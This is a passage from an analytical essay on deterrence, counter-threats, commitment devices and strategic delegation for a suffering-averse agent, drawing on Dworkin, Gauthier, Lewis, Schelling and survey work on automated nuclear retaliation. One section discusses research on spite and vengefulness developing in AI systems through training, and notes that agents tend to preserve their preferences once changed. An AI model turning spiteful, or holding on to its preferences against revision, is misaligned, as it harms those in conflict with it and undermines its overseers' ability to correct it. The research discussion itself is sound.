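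Dworkin also thinks it is wrong to threaten innocent people, and uses two imaginary missile shields to explain why intentions might matter apart from their consequences. Each shield turns back half of the incoming missiles. The first redirects them to enemy cities, and the second returns them to their launch sites, many of which happen to be near cities. Both shields could put equal numbers of innocent people at risk, but only the first depends on endangering them. If the enemy dispersed its urban population, the defender would have to re-aim the first shield to keep its threat effective. A defender with the second shield would not need to change anything if the enemy moved its launch sites away from cities.

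Dworkin thinks using a shield that returns missiles to their launch sites is permissible, but using one aimed at cities is not. A suffering-averse agent could agree if its rule covered only harm it intended. If the rule covered all the suffering the agent caused, the two shields would be equally bad whenever they hurt the same number of people.

### Accepting the retaliation

David Gauthier took the opposite view in 1984, arguing that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to carry it out. In Dworkin's everyday example of such a commitment, a seller would accept $100 for something and a buyer would pay up to $150. The buyer offers $110, and the seller commits to refusing anything below $125 in the hope of a better offer. If the buyer won't go higher, the seller loses a $10 gain by refusing, but the commitment may still have been the best bet. On Gauthier's 1984 view,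 it is rational for the seller to keep to it.

If Gauthier was right, an agent that gives suffering a finite weight could retaliate because doing so was part of the policy with the least expected suffering. An agent with an absolute rule that forbids the retaliation still could not, however good the policy was.

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) objects that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. MacIntosh raises what he calls the reversion problem. Gauthier's agent adopts whatever disposition best serves its aims. Before the attack, this is a disposition to retaliate. After the attack, the disposition can no longer prevent anything, so dropping it serves the agent's aims better. The enemy can foresee this, so the counter-threat fails.

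Gauthier changed his mind in 1994. On his new theory, as MacIntosh explains it, forming an intention is rational only if one expects that carrying it out would leave one better off than never having formed it. A promise to repay someone who helps first can pass this test, because one may be better off after repaying them than with no deal. A counter-threat that has failed can't pass it. In the example, retaliating leaves a total of 1,800 units of suffering, while a target that had never formed the intention would face at most 1,000. MacIntosh finds it odd that, on this theory, people who want to reduce harm can't deter it "precisely and strangely because of their aversion to harm".

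### Judging the intention and the act separately

Lewis, like Kavka, accepts that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He imagines missile crews who formed the intention to retaliate because having that intention was the best way to protect their country. They have done a great service, and they are also prepared to commit a massacre. Lewis sees no need to give a single verdict on whether they are good people.

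This view removes a moral objection for an agent that gives suffering a finite weight. It also removes the objection for an agent whose rule covers only acts, provided the rule lets the agent take a small risk of breaking the rule. It doesn't help an agent that rejects even making the threat.

But an agent that is permitted to form an intention may still be unable to form it. Lewis recognises that muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice isn't enough. He thinks an agent would have to implant in itself a desire to retaliate, which might not fit with anything else it wants. If the agent then retaliated, it would satisfy that desire but act against its desires as a whole.

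Lewis also argues that real nuclear deterrence doesn't require intending a retaliation one thinks wrong. After an attack, no commander could know that retaliating was useless. It might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, or help to stop the war. The commander's sincere intention can therefore be to retaliate only if, and as far as, it would be right. Since even a limited nuclear strike would be terrible, this intention is enough to deter.

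An agent that gives suffering a finite weight could adopt a similar policy of retaliating if and only if it expected this to prevent more suffering than it caused. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the target would retaliate, and retaliation would cost the threatener $10,000. The threatener then expects to lose $3,000, and the target has neither lied nor changed its values. This is the most useful part of Lewis's reply for such an agent, because it does not require a wrongful intention.

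The policy works less well when the target's means of retaliating are limited. Lewis relies on an arsenal so large that any useful strike would do enormous damage, and on a situation so confused that nobody could be sure a strike was useless. In a simpler conflict, the threatener might know that retaliation would achieve nothing. Lewis also reports Kavka and Kenny's objection that limited threats deter only because an all-out threat lies behind them, and that carrying out that threat would be pure vengeance. He answers that nobody could recognise an all-out attack while it was happening, and that the limited threat is frightening enough anyway. An agent with an absolute rule against causing suffering gains nothing from the policy, because it never thinks causing suffering is right.

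### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh thinks the target should revise its aims before it forms the intention to retaliate. It starts out wanting to minimise all harm, then comes to want to minimise all harm except the harm needed to carry out a threat meant to deter an attack. Retaliating would serve this new aim, so a rational agent could sincerely intend it.

This avoids the reversion problem. After an attack, the agent has no reason to return to its old aim, because doing so would prevent it from achieving the new one. It would refrain from retaliating only if it learned that its assumptions had been wrong, for example that no threat could have made this attacker less likely to attack.

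Kavka would call such a change self-corruption. MacIntosh thinks it is unfair to condemn the agent as a monster for it, since people would also have condemned it for doing nothing to prevent the destruction. He also thinks a fully rational agent's aims would change automatically, as its beliefs do when it sees new evidence. But beliefs respond to evidence that they are true, not to the advantages of holding them. Knowing that it would be useful to want revenge may not make anyone want it, so the agent might still need some practical method of changing its motives.

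The proposal suits an agent that gives suffering a finite weight, because its original aim gives it reason to make the change. MacIntosh argues that people with fixed moral aims should accept the proposal too. Otherwise their principles would require them both to do whatever promotes their aim, including acquiring the intention to retaliate, and never to acquire an intention that conflicts with that aim.

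This argument is weaker against an agent whose rule only forbids causing suffering. The agent can obey the rule by doing nothing, even if the result is terrible, so the rule doesn't require it to acquire the intention to retaliate. An agent that refuses even to make threats has no reason to revise its aims either. An agent that does revise them gains credibility only because it is no longer averse to the suffering its retaliation would cause.

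### If only the threatener would suffer

Kavka's definition requires the retaliation to harm innocent people. If only the threatener would suffer, many moral views no longer provide a conclusive reason against retaliating, and the paradox disappears. Dworkin thinks threatening an aggressor is obviously justified, for the same reason that using force in self-defence is. The threatened harm must not exceed what the target could do to stop an attack in progress. Once the target is entitled to make the threat, it doesn't need a separate moral justification for carrying it out.

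Dworkin supports this with the example of a law that makes drunk drivers pay into a fund for accident victims. Such drivers know about the fine, can avoid it by staying sober and have no right to drive drunk. A threatener that has received a counter-threat is in a similar position, but innocent people in its country usually can't prevent the act that would bring retaliation on them. Lewis also distinguishes vengeance on an enemy who chose to attack from vengeance on that enemy's powerless subjects. He won't condemn people for wanting revenge on the attacker, because he thinks this desire is closely connected with loyalty to their own people.

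A suffering-averse agent may not make the same distinction. If it gives suffering a finite weight whoever experiences it, the threatener's suffering still counts, but there is less of it. Suppose retaliation would cause 10 units of suffering, all to the attacker. Considering suffering alone, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of another 1,000-unit attack by more than 1 percentage point. Retaliation that caused 800 units would have to reduce that chance by more than 80 points. The agent could therefore sincerely intend the less harmful retaliation in many more cases. If retaliating would prevent nothing, though, the agent would still consider it pointless suffering and have trouble intending it.

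An absolute rule against making anyone suffer would forbid an agent to retaliate, however guilty the threatener was, while a rule against making innocent people suffer would leave it free to retaliate against the threatener. An agent that refuses to threaten what it would be wrong to do could therefore make a counter-threat only if its rule allowed the retaliation. A threatener could exploit a rule that protects only the innocent by staying so close to innocent people that the agent could not hurt the threatener without hurting them too.

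## Binding oneself to retaliate

A target that would never choose to retaliate after an attack may be able to bind itself to do so beforehand. It could build a machine that retaliates automatically, stake so much money or reputation on retaliating that backing down would be worse than following through, or change itself so that it wants revenge. Any of these commitment devices could make a counter-threat credible even if the target thinks retaliating would be pointless or wrong.

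### Giving up the freedom to back down

In his 1956 essay, Schelling argues that freedom to give way is often a weakness in bargaining, because the other side knows that a bargainer would rather give way than end up with nothing. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says he won't go higher, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

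Bob could stake money on a counter-threat in the same way. In the earlier example, retaliating cost him $1,000 plus suffering that he priced at $1,200, so he would not do it without some future benefit. Suppose he has placed $2,500 out of Alice's reach with a third party, who keeps it if Bob fails to retaliate. Retaliating still costs him $2,200, but backing down now costs him $2,500, so he retaliates. If Bob were indifferent to suffering, he would need to stake only a little over $1,000.

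Schelling warns that people can often get out of such contracts. Once Alice has pressed her button, neither she nor Bob wants him to retaliate. The third party gets nothing if Bob retaliates, so it should accept a small payment to release him from the contract. Bob could make this harder by betting with many people, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

A commitment device has to be irreversible, or at least very hard to undo. Schelling argues that any loophole the threatener can see weakens the counter-threat, so the target should leave itself as little room for judgement as possible and tie retaliation to acts that everyone can observe. This may mean penalising something harmless in itself, such as carrying a weapon, and a suffering-averse target might then hurt someone who never meant to attack.

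The threatener must also learn of the device before making a binding threat. If Alice has already bound herself to press her button unless Bob pays, a device that Bob sets up afterwards can't deter her and only ensures that both of them suffer if he refuses to pay.

Some commitments to retaliate can be built up gradually. Schelling describes a government that threatens to end foreign aid if the recipient misuses it. Ending all aid would hurt both sides so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A threat to cut aid a little for each small misuse is easier to believe, and each cut is evidence that the next will follow. This approach suits a suffering-averse target because the early penalties do little harm, but it works only if the threatener also offends in small steps.

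### When binding oneself reduces suffering

An agent that judges acts by their consequences should bind itself to retaliate if doing so lowers the total harm it expects. Let *H* be the harm an attack would do and *R* the suffering that retaliation would cause. Binding itself lowers the chance of an attack from *p*₀ to *p*₁, but creates a chance *e* of retaliating by mistake when nobody has attacked.

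Without the device, the agent doesn't retaliate and the expected harm is *p*₀*H*. With it, every attack leads to retaliation, and some retaliation happens by mistake. The agent should therefore bind itself if

*p*₁(*H* + *R*) + *eR* < *p*₀*H*

Rearranging gives (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H* > (*p*₁ + *e*)*R*. The harm from the attacks the device prevents must exceed the suffering from all the retaliation it causes.

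Suppose *H* and *R* are both 100 and the chance of an attack without the device is 0.10, so the expected harm is 10.

| Situation | *p*₁ | *e* | Expected harm with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device deters well and seldom errs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 |
| It deters well but errs more often | 0.02 | 0.07 | 11 |
| The threatener doesn't know about it | 0.10 | 0.01 | 21 |

A reliable device halves the expected harm. A device stops being worthwhile once the chance of a mistake reaches 6 per cent, or if it fails to bring the chance of an attack below 4.5 per cent. A secret device is much worse than none, because it adds retaliation without deterring anyone. The agent should install a device only if the chance that the threatener will overlook or disbelieve it is below about 31 per cent, assuming that a threatener who does so is as likely to attack as before.

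Even these figures may be too favourable. The victim of a mistaken retaliation might strike back. If it always did, and caused another 100 units of harm, the highest acceptable value of *e* would fall from 0.06 to 0.03. A device might also alarm others enough to make an attack more likely. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

An agent could reduce mistakes by keeping a way to cancel the retaliation. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the warning on. A fully automatic system would have had no officer to make that decision. But a suffering-averse agent that could cancel a mistaken retaliation could probably cancel a justified one too, and the threatener would expect it to. The agent would need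 an override that worked only when no attack had happened, and building one would be at least as hard as building a reliable attack detector.

### Leaving retaliation partly to chance

A target can also bind itself to retaliate with some probability instead of with certainty. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, shows that smaller threats can be better because threats sometimes fail and are sometimes carried out by accident. If threats always worked, an excessive one would do no harm, because nobody would have to carry it out. In one of his examples, a guard dog that is more likely to bite intruders may also be more likely to bite innocent passers-by.

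The chance of retaliation only needs to be large enough to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would gain $1,000 if the target did nothing and lose $3,000 if the target retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is above one in four, the attacker would lose money on average.

Such a lottery can greatly reduce expected suffering. In the 100-unit attack above, suppose a one-in-four chance of retaliation is enough to keep the chance of an attack at 0.02, and that mistaken retaliation also becomes a quarter as likely. Expected harm with the reliable device then falls from 5 to 2.75. With the error-prone device, which did more harm than good at full strength, it falls to 4.25. But if the weaker threat let the chance of an attack rise to 0.05, expected harm with the reliable device would be 6.5, and certain retaliation would be better.

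If a target threatens to retaliate only with some probability, something it doesn't control has to determine whether it retaliates. Schelling points out that someone who says only that he *may* retaliate has admitted that he is still free to decide, and a threatener can guess that a suffering-averse target would decide not to.

Schelling thought that nuclear powers already made threats of this kind. Neither side in a limited war can be sure of keeping it limited, so a country that would never deliberately choose all-out war can still credibly threaten to run a risk of it. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, a one-in-twenty risk probably won't lead to all-out war, but it is still a bad risk for an agent that cares about everyone who would suffer in such a war.

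### Agents that a device cannot help

If an agent has a rule against causing suffering, reducing the total harm isn't enough to justify a device. The reliable device halves the expected harm, but it also raises the agent's own chance of causing suffering from zero to 3 per cent (2 per cent from retaliating against a real attack and 1 per cent from a mistake). The agent could avoid this conclusion only if its rule covered its direct actions but not the effects of devices it sets up, and that would be a strange rule for an agent that minds suffering. A rule that tolerated small risks of breaking it, like the principle Kavka assumed, might permit the device. An agent that refuses even to make threats could not use the device, since the device deters only by threatening.

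A suffering-averse agent can't make its counter-threat credible by staking money on retaliating. If the agent believes no benefit can justify causing suffering, no deposit is large enough to make it retaliate, and a threatener who knows this will expect it to give up the deposit instead.

An agent that gives suffering a finite weight can use a device to make its counter-threat credible and still gain no leverage. As in the 100-unit example, even a fully credible counter-threat is useless to an agent that dreads the retaliation enough, and it would dread a machine's retaliation as much as its own.

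Bob has a related problem, since being bound to retaliate gives him more to lose by refusing to pay. His device deters Alice only if she thinks he might refuse. If she were certain he would pay, she could bind herself to press and make her demand without expecting to lose anything. To prevent this, Bob would also have to bind himself to refuse, or to punish Alice just for making the threat.

### Nuclear threats carried out by computers

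During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working communications link to the Soviet leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The system made sure that someone could retaliate even if the leaders were dead, but a person still had to decide to launch.

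Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether handing the final decision to a computer would make a nuclear threat more believable. They published the peer-reviewed version as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Their three survey experiments described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, humans keep control of the weapons, and in the other, an artificial intelligence system launches automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO's move. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

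In the first two surveys, members of the British public each read only one version. In the third, Members of Parliament each read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
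| Estimated risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first survey, people given the automated version read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second survey left this sentence out, which may help explain why automation had a less certain effect there on support for defying the threat.

The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar technology, and preferred not to gamble. Or the MPs may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

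Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call these effects "meaningful but modest". In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of people still supported defying the threat. The accident estimates are also reason for caution, although they measure people's beliefs, not how such a system would perform. In the worked example, if *e* rose by even half of the 13 points found in the first survey, this would cancel the device's entire benefit.

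The experiments describe an aggressor trying to protect a conquest, led by someone whom the MPs already thought fairly likely to use nuclear weapons, so they don't directly test a scrupulous target's counter-threat. Automation might add more credibility to the threats of a target that nobody expects to retaliate, because those threats start out less credible. But such a target would also have more trouble persuading people that it had really switched the system on. The surveys removed this doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm the order. In practice, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a state is unlikely to share its source code, and may bluff about having an automatic system to get the benefits without the danger. A suffering-averse target could at least show that binding itself fits its values by publishing a calculation like the one above.

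Automation itself did not seem to provoke much extra hostility. In the 2025 version, Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated threats did more than vague threats to make the public see Russia as dangerous and favour higher military spending. But in the first survey of the published study, automated threats did not affect these attitudes significantly more than explicit nuclear threats under human control did.

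### Becoming vengeful

A target that wanted revenge would not need a machine to bind it to retaliate. Schelling's 1956 essay mentions pretending to want revenge as a way to make a threat credible, but he thought this would be easiest for people who really were vengeful. The economist Robert Frank developed a wider theory of emotions as commitment devices, which Collins (2012) summarises in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*. The theory covers guilt as well as anger, since guilt can keep people from cheating when cheating would benefit them.

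*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory relies on a version of Gauthier's early view of commitment, and that critics have refuted this view. The objection is less damaging if anger is a motive that people can't turn off, since others may fear an angry person whether or not the anger is rational.

Vengefulness may not pay in the long run. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) models a population in which people sometimes act by mistake and can't perfectly observe who is vengeful. In one long-run outcome, vengeful and non-vengeful people both survive and gain from dealing with each other. In another, only the non-vengeful survive and nobody makes those gains.

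Vengefulness might also develop in AI systems. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. They count vengefulness as one form of it. Training could favour a spiteful AI if other agents gave in to it, believing it would accept large losses in a conflict. Macé and colleagues want to make spite less likely because a spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less and may even want others to suffer.

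They acknowledge that this could backfire. If an AI that shared human values seemed less spiteful, its competitors might offer it worse deals. This is the problem of the suffering-averse agent in another form, and Macé and colleagues give three reasons to expect the effect to be small:

- Other agents may not know enough about what shapes the AI's preferences to notice that it has become less spiteful.
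- They may already have made commitments that don't depend on how spiteful it is.
- Reducing spite probably matters most when developers have failed to give the AI the goals they intended. People would then have less reason to worry about others exploiting it.

The first reason is strong only while AI systems' motives are hard to read, because a competitor that could inspect them might quickly notice the change. But spite is a poor commitment device when motives are hidden. Macé and colleagues cite models in which evolution doesn't favour caring about other agents' outcomes, whether kindly or spitefully, when nobody can observe such preferences. The third reason concerns whether people should mind if an AI loses bargaining power, so it doesn't reassure a suffering-averse agent worried about losing its own. Overall, Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good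 than harm.

### Damage that outlasts the threat

An agent that becomes vengeful stops dreading its own retaliation, an advantage that building a machine does not offer. In the 100-unit example, B's share would rise from 30 to 50 as the weight it gave to suffering fell from 40 to zero. A change of motive can therefore restore both credibility and leverage, while an automatic device restores only credibility.

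But in doing this, the agent gives up the values it wanted to protect, which Kavka would call corrupting itself, and it may never get them back. Macé and colleagues point out that agents tend to preserve their preferences, so a vengeful agent would have little reason to make itself gentle again once the danger had passed. An agent that had instead built a machine to retaliate would still want to dismantle it, and could set it to expire after a fixed time.

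A desire for revenge can also spread beyond the conflicts in which it deters anyone. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of psychological research by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which suggests that people who take revenge often focus more on matching the punishment to the offence than on preventing future harm, and that they punish strangers they know they will never meet again. Something similar could happen in AI training. If agents cooperate because they all fear a harsh punishment, no agent ever has to carry it out, so training gives no signal that the punishment is too harsh.

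The break-even formula can include this damage. Let *D* be the suffering that the new motive is expected to cause in all the agent's other dealings. The agent should then change itself only if

*p*₁(*H* + *R*) + *eR* + *D* < *p*₀*H*

In the example with the reliable device, *D* must be less than 5. If the agent took revenge for ten trivial slights and caused one unit of suffering each time, the expected harm would rise from 5 to 15, more than the 10 expected if it had never changed.

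### Racing to commit first

Threateners can use commitment devices too. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins the bargain, because the other person can only accept or refuse. But if the two bargain by letter, each may make a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. They are then stuck with incompatible commitments and can't reach a deal.

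Suppose Alice can bind herself to press her button unless Bob pays $1,000. Bob can bind himself to refuse and to retaliate if she presses.

| Who makes a commitment | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, and Bob finds out and pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob, and Alice finds out and makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both, before either finds out | $7,500 | −$1,000 |

Alice gains $1,000 if she is first and loses $2,500 if they collide, so she should bind herself if she is more than 71 per cent sure that Bob has not bound himself. If Bob expects Alice to bind herself unless she learns of his commitment in time, being first saves him $1,000. A collision leaves him $10,000 worse off than paying, and he counts the suffering his retaliation causes as a further $1,200 loss. He should therefore bind himself only if he is at least about 92 per cent sure of being first. If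 he ignored the suffering, he would still need to be about 91 per cent sure, so his main disadvantage is the damage Alice's button can do.

Bob should accept more risk if paying would invite further demands. If giving in would cost him $4,000 in total and refusing would end the demands, he would need to be only about 67 per cent sure of being first.

A target can improve its chances by announcing a standing commitment to retaliate before it knows who might threaten it, while a threatener usually must first find someone with something to give. Being predictable may also help the target. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann reports an argument that an agent can benefit from being worse at prediction than its opponent, because the opponent can foresee the agent's commitments and has to adapt to them, much as if the agent had moved first. By contrast, Schelling notes that someone who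 can't receive messages may have the advantage, because a commitment he never hears about can't deter him.

Racing makes the devices more dangerous. A hurried agent may install one before testing it properly, which raises *e*, or before telling everyone about it, which keeps *p*₁ high. Fear of a collision may restrain both sides, but Schelling observes that in most of the world people have no simple, universally recognised way to bind themselves. Each side may then think the other's commitment is a bluff until it is too late to withdraw its own.

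## Delegating retaliation to a less scrupulous agent

A target that can't bring itself to retaliate, and doesn't want to become vengeful, can hand the decision to someone else. Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal appoints a delegate with different preferences because other people will treat the delegate differently. *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) cites several studies that conclude voters should leave monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about fighting inflation than they do. A suffering-averse target would look for a delegate who cares less about suffering than it does.

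### Giving Carol the button

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that Alice and Bob would each gain $2,000 in reputation by following through. Pressing her button costs Alice $500, and retaliation would cost her another $2,000. Retaliating costs Bob $1,000 plus suffering that he prices at $1,200. Bob now gives his button to Carol, who values his money and reputation as he does but doesn't mind the suffering.

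| Who controls Bob's button | Benefit of retaliating | Cost, as that person counts it | Alice's net gain from pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, who would not retaliate | $2,000 | $2,200 | $1,500 |
| Carol, who would retaliate | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$500 |

With Carol in control, Alice would lose money by pressing. Bob can therefore refuse to pay, and Alice has no reason to threaten him. If all goes well, Carol never uses the button and nobody suffers.

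This works only if Alice knows about Carol. If Alice believes with probability *q* that Carol controls the button, she expects to make $1,500 − $2,000*q* by pressing, so she will hold back only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Carol controls it.

Bob must also be unable to take the button back. Alice can foresee that if she presses hers anyway, he will want to overrule Carol, because by his own reckoning retaliation would leave him $200 worse off. A penalty of more than $200 for dismissing Carol would stop him, unless he had an absolute rule against causing suffering. Segendorff gives the example of a president whose decision the population may let stand because it knows that mass protests would cause a damaging crisis.

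Finally, Carol must use the button only for retaliation. If Alice expects Carol to attack her regardless, Alice gains nothing by leaving Bob alone. Carol might also start extorting money from Alice or Bob. Bob would have to include the suffering from such misuse in the break-even calculation, as he would if he made himself vengeful. His ideal delegate shares his scruples about everything except retaliation, and such people may be rare.

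### Bargaining and retaliating

Carol can give Bob more leverage as well as more credibility, but only if she also does the bargaining. In the 100-unit example, B gets 30 units without a counter-threat and 50 with one that it doesn't dread. Suppose B would never retaliate itself, and counts the suffering from retaliation as a loss of 40 units even when its delegate retaliates.

| Who bargains with A | Who decides whether to retaliate | B's share |
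|---|---|---|
| B | B | 30 |
| B | Delegate | 30 |
| Delegate | B | 30 |
| Delegate | Delegate | 50 |

If B does its own bargaining, it will give up a lot to prevent the delegate from retaliating. If the delegate only bargains, A knows that nothing will happen to it if the talks fail. B therefore has to hand over both the bargaining and the decision to retaliate. It then gets the terms that a ruthless agent would get while keeping its own values, but it accepts a risk that it would not have taken itself. If the talks fail, B is left at −90 by its own count.

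### When the appointment is hard to see

Threateners may have trouble finding out whom a target has appointed, and on what terms. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports critics' objection that delegation can't serve as a commitment if the other side can't observe the delegate's contract. If Bob, the target, appoints a delegate secretly, his choice can't influence Alice, the threatener, so he has no reason to choose anyone who would act differently from him. Alice can work this out, so she expects any unknown delegate to act as Bob would.

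In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) describe situations in which delegation helps even though nobody can observe it and the principals could have acted for themselves. Whether it helps depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the situation may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

Whether Alice finds out about Carol matters a great deal to Bob. Suppose Carol charges $100. If Alice doesn't find out, she threatens Bob, he pays the $1,000, and Carol does nothing. If Alice does find out, Bob keeps his $1,000. Hiring Carol is therefore worthwhile if the chance of Alice finding out is above one in ten. Offering Carol a bonus for retaliating may also be more reliable than instructing her to, since Bob could quietly withdraw an instruction, while a bonus gives Carol her own reason to follow through.

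Bob could also falsely claim to have appointed Carol. In *Lying about Delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu (2015) tested how people respond to such claims, using 255 participants at a business school in Dijon. They adapted the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The proposer had 200 units and could let a third person choose the offer. A proposer who made the decision himself could admit it and offer 80 units, or blame the third person and offer 30. If the responder accepted, the honest proposer got 120 units and the liar got 160, after paying the third person 10. The responder couldn't check who had made the decision.

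Many proposers lied about delegating, although 20 per cent of the third players refused to act as scapegoats. Responders accepted poor offers more readily when proposers could lie about delegating, and most readily when the third player was free to refuse. Sutan and Vranceanu point out that a claim to have delegated carries some information as long as some people are honest. By the same logic, Alice may take Bob's claim seriously if other targets do appoint people like Carol. But Alice has to decide whom to fear, which is a different decision from the responders' choice of whom to blame for a bad offer.

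### When the threatener appoints a delegate too

Threateners can appoint delegates too. Segendorff's *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining* analyses what happens when both sides do. In its model, two nations each divide one unit of resources between something that benefits only themselves, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each nation's principal chooses an agent to negotiate how much each side will contribute to the shared good.

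Under what Segendorff calls weak delegation, the agents only negotiate. If they fail to agree, each principal decides what her nation will contribute. He proves that both principals do better under weak delegation than they would without any agreement. In equilibrium, however, at least one principal delegates, and at least one ends up worse off than if both had negotiated in person.

Under strong delegation, the agents also decide what happens if the talks fail. Each principal therefore wants an agent who cares less about the shared good than she does. Such an agent would contribute little after a breakdown, so the other side has to offer him more to avoid one. Segendorff proves that unless one principal appoints an agent with the strongest possible taste for the private good, the nations contribute less than they would have without any agreement, and both principals are worse off.

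In his numerical example, the principals' taste for the private good is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The principals appoint agents whose taste is 0.28 under weak delegation and 0.5 under strong delegation. The last row below applies his payoff function to a case he does not report, in which only one principal delegates.

| Arrangement | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
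| No agreement | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Both negotiate in person | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Both use weak delegation | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Both use strong delegation | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Only the first uses strong delegation, with an agent at 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both delegate than if neither does. Limiting the agents' authority would avoid this outcome, but in a second essay Segendorff lets the principals choose how much authority to give their agents, and they choose to give full authority.

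The "threat" in this model is only to contribute less to something both sides want, and Segendorff acknowledges that his results depend on the payoff function. Retaliation that causes suffering makes a breakdown worse. If two parties in the 100-unit example are equally and strongly averse to suffering and both appoint ruthless delegates, they still divide the units equally, but a breakdown leaves each at −50 instead of 0, not including the weight each gives to the suffering.

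Delegation can also lead to peace. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show that if everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any efficient outcome of a game can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Efficient outcomes include those in which the threatener gets nearly everything, so the theorem doesn't imply that the target will do well.

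### Delegates who hate the other side

Alice might choose a delegate who hates Bob. In *On Hatred*, Klumpp and Mialon (2013) model hatred as reverse altruism, in which a hateful person gives some weight to the other side's losses and correspondingly less to their own gains. They find that hateful people are harder to deter with penalties.

With Carol in control of Bob's button, pressing costs Alice $500 overall. It costs Bob $9,000, which is his fortune plus the price of retaliating, minus the value of the reputation he gains. Suppose Alice's delegate wants to protect her money but also wants Bob to lose his. If the delegate puts more than about 5 per cent weight on Bob's losses, they would press anyway, so Carol would no longer deter an attack. Above about 24 per cent, they would press even after Bob had paid, despite the extra damage to Alice's reputation, so Bob would have no reason to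 pay. Alice therefore needs a delegate whose weight on Bob's losses is between about 5 and 24 per cent.

Bob can't safely copy her. Klumpp and Mialon also study a contest for a prize worth 1, in which each unit of effort lowers the weaker side's payoff more than the stronger side's. They show that hatred can help the stronger side but not the weaker one. If effort lowers the weaker side's payoff twice as much, their formulas give the stronger side an expected material payoff of 0.444 and the weaker side 0.111. A hatred of 0.2 raises the stronger side's payoff to 0.459 if only that side has it. If only the weaker side has it, the weaker side's payoff falls to 0.089, because it wastes effort on a contest it will probably lose. Their model has no delegates, but it suggests that a weak target should avoid appointing someone who wants to fight for its own sake.

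### Experiments on delegation

Fershtman and Gneezy let proposers in an ultimatum game use a delegate to make the offer. According to Sutan and Vranceanu, proposers earned significantly more when they used one, even though the delegate had no better information and could make no extra commitment. Responders may have stopped blaming the proposer for an unfair offer or been reluctant to punish the delegate.

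This is evidence that delegation protects the person who makes an unfair demand. A responder who rejects an offer is retaliating at a cost to himself, and in these experiments people did so less often when a delegate had made the offer. In other experiments that Sutan and Vranceanu review, people also punished unfair decisions less if the person responsible had delegated them. A threatener may therefore gain by using a delegate against targets that would otherwise retaliate, but it gains nothing this way against a target that never retaliates. These results also don't show that a target could deter anyone by appointing a delegate to retaliate for it.

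*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Recipients couldn't punish anyone, so the principals weren't delegating to avoid retaliation. Hamman and colleagues think the principals didn't feel they were behaving unfairly, because they had only hired someone.

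That should worry a suffering-averse principal, because delegation may weaken its own scruples as well as the restraint exercised on its behalf. But the agents in these experiments only withheld money from people who had done nothing wrong. They were not inflicting pain or responding to an attack. An agent willing to be selfish on someone's behalf might not be willing to accept a loss to hurt an aggressor.

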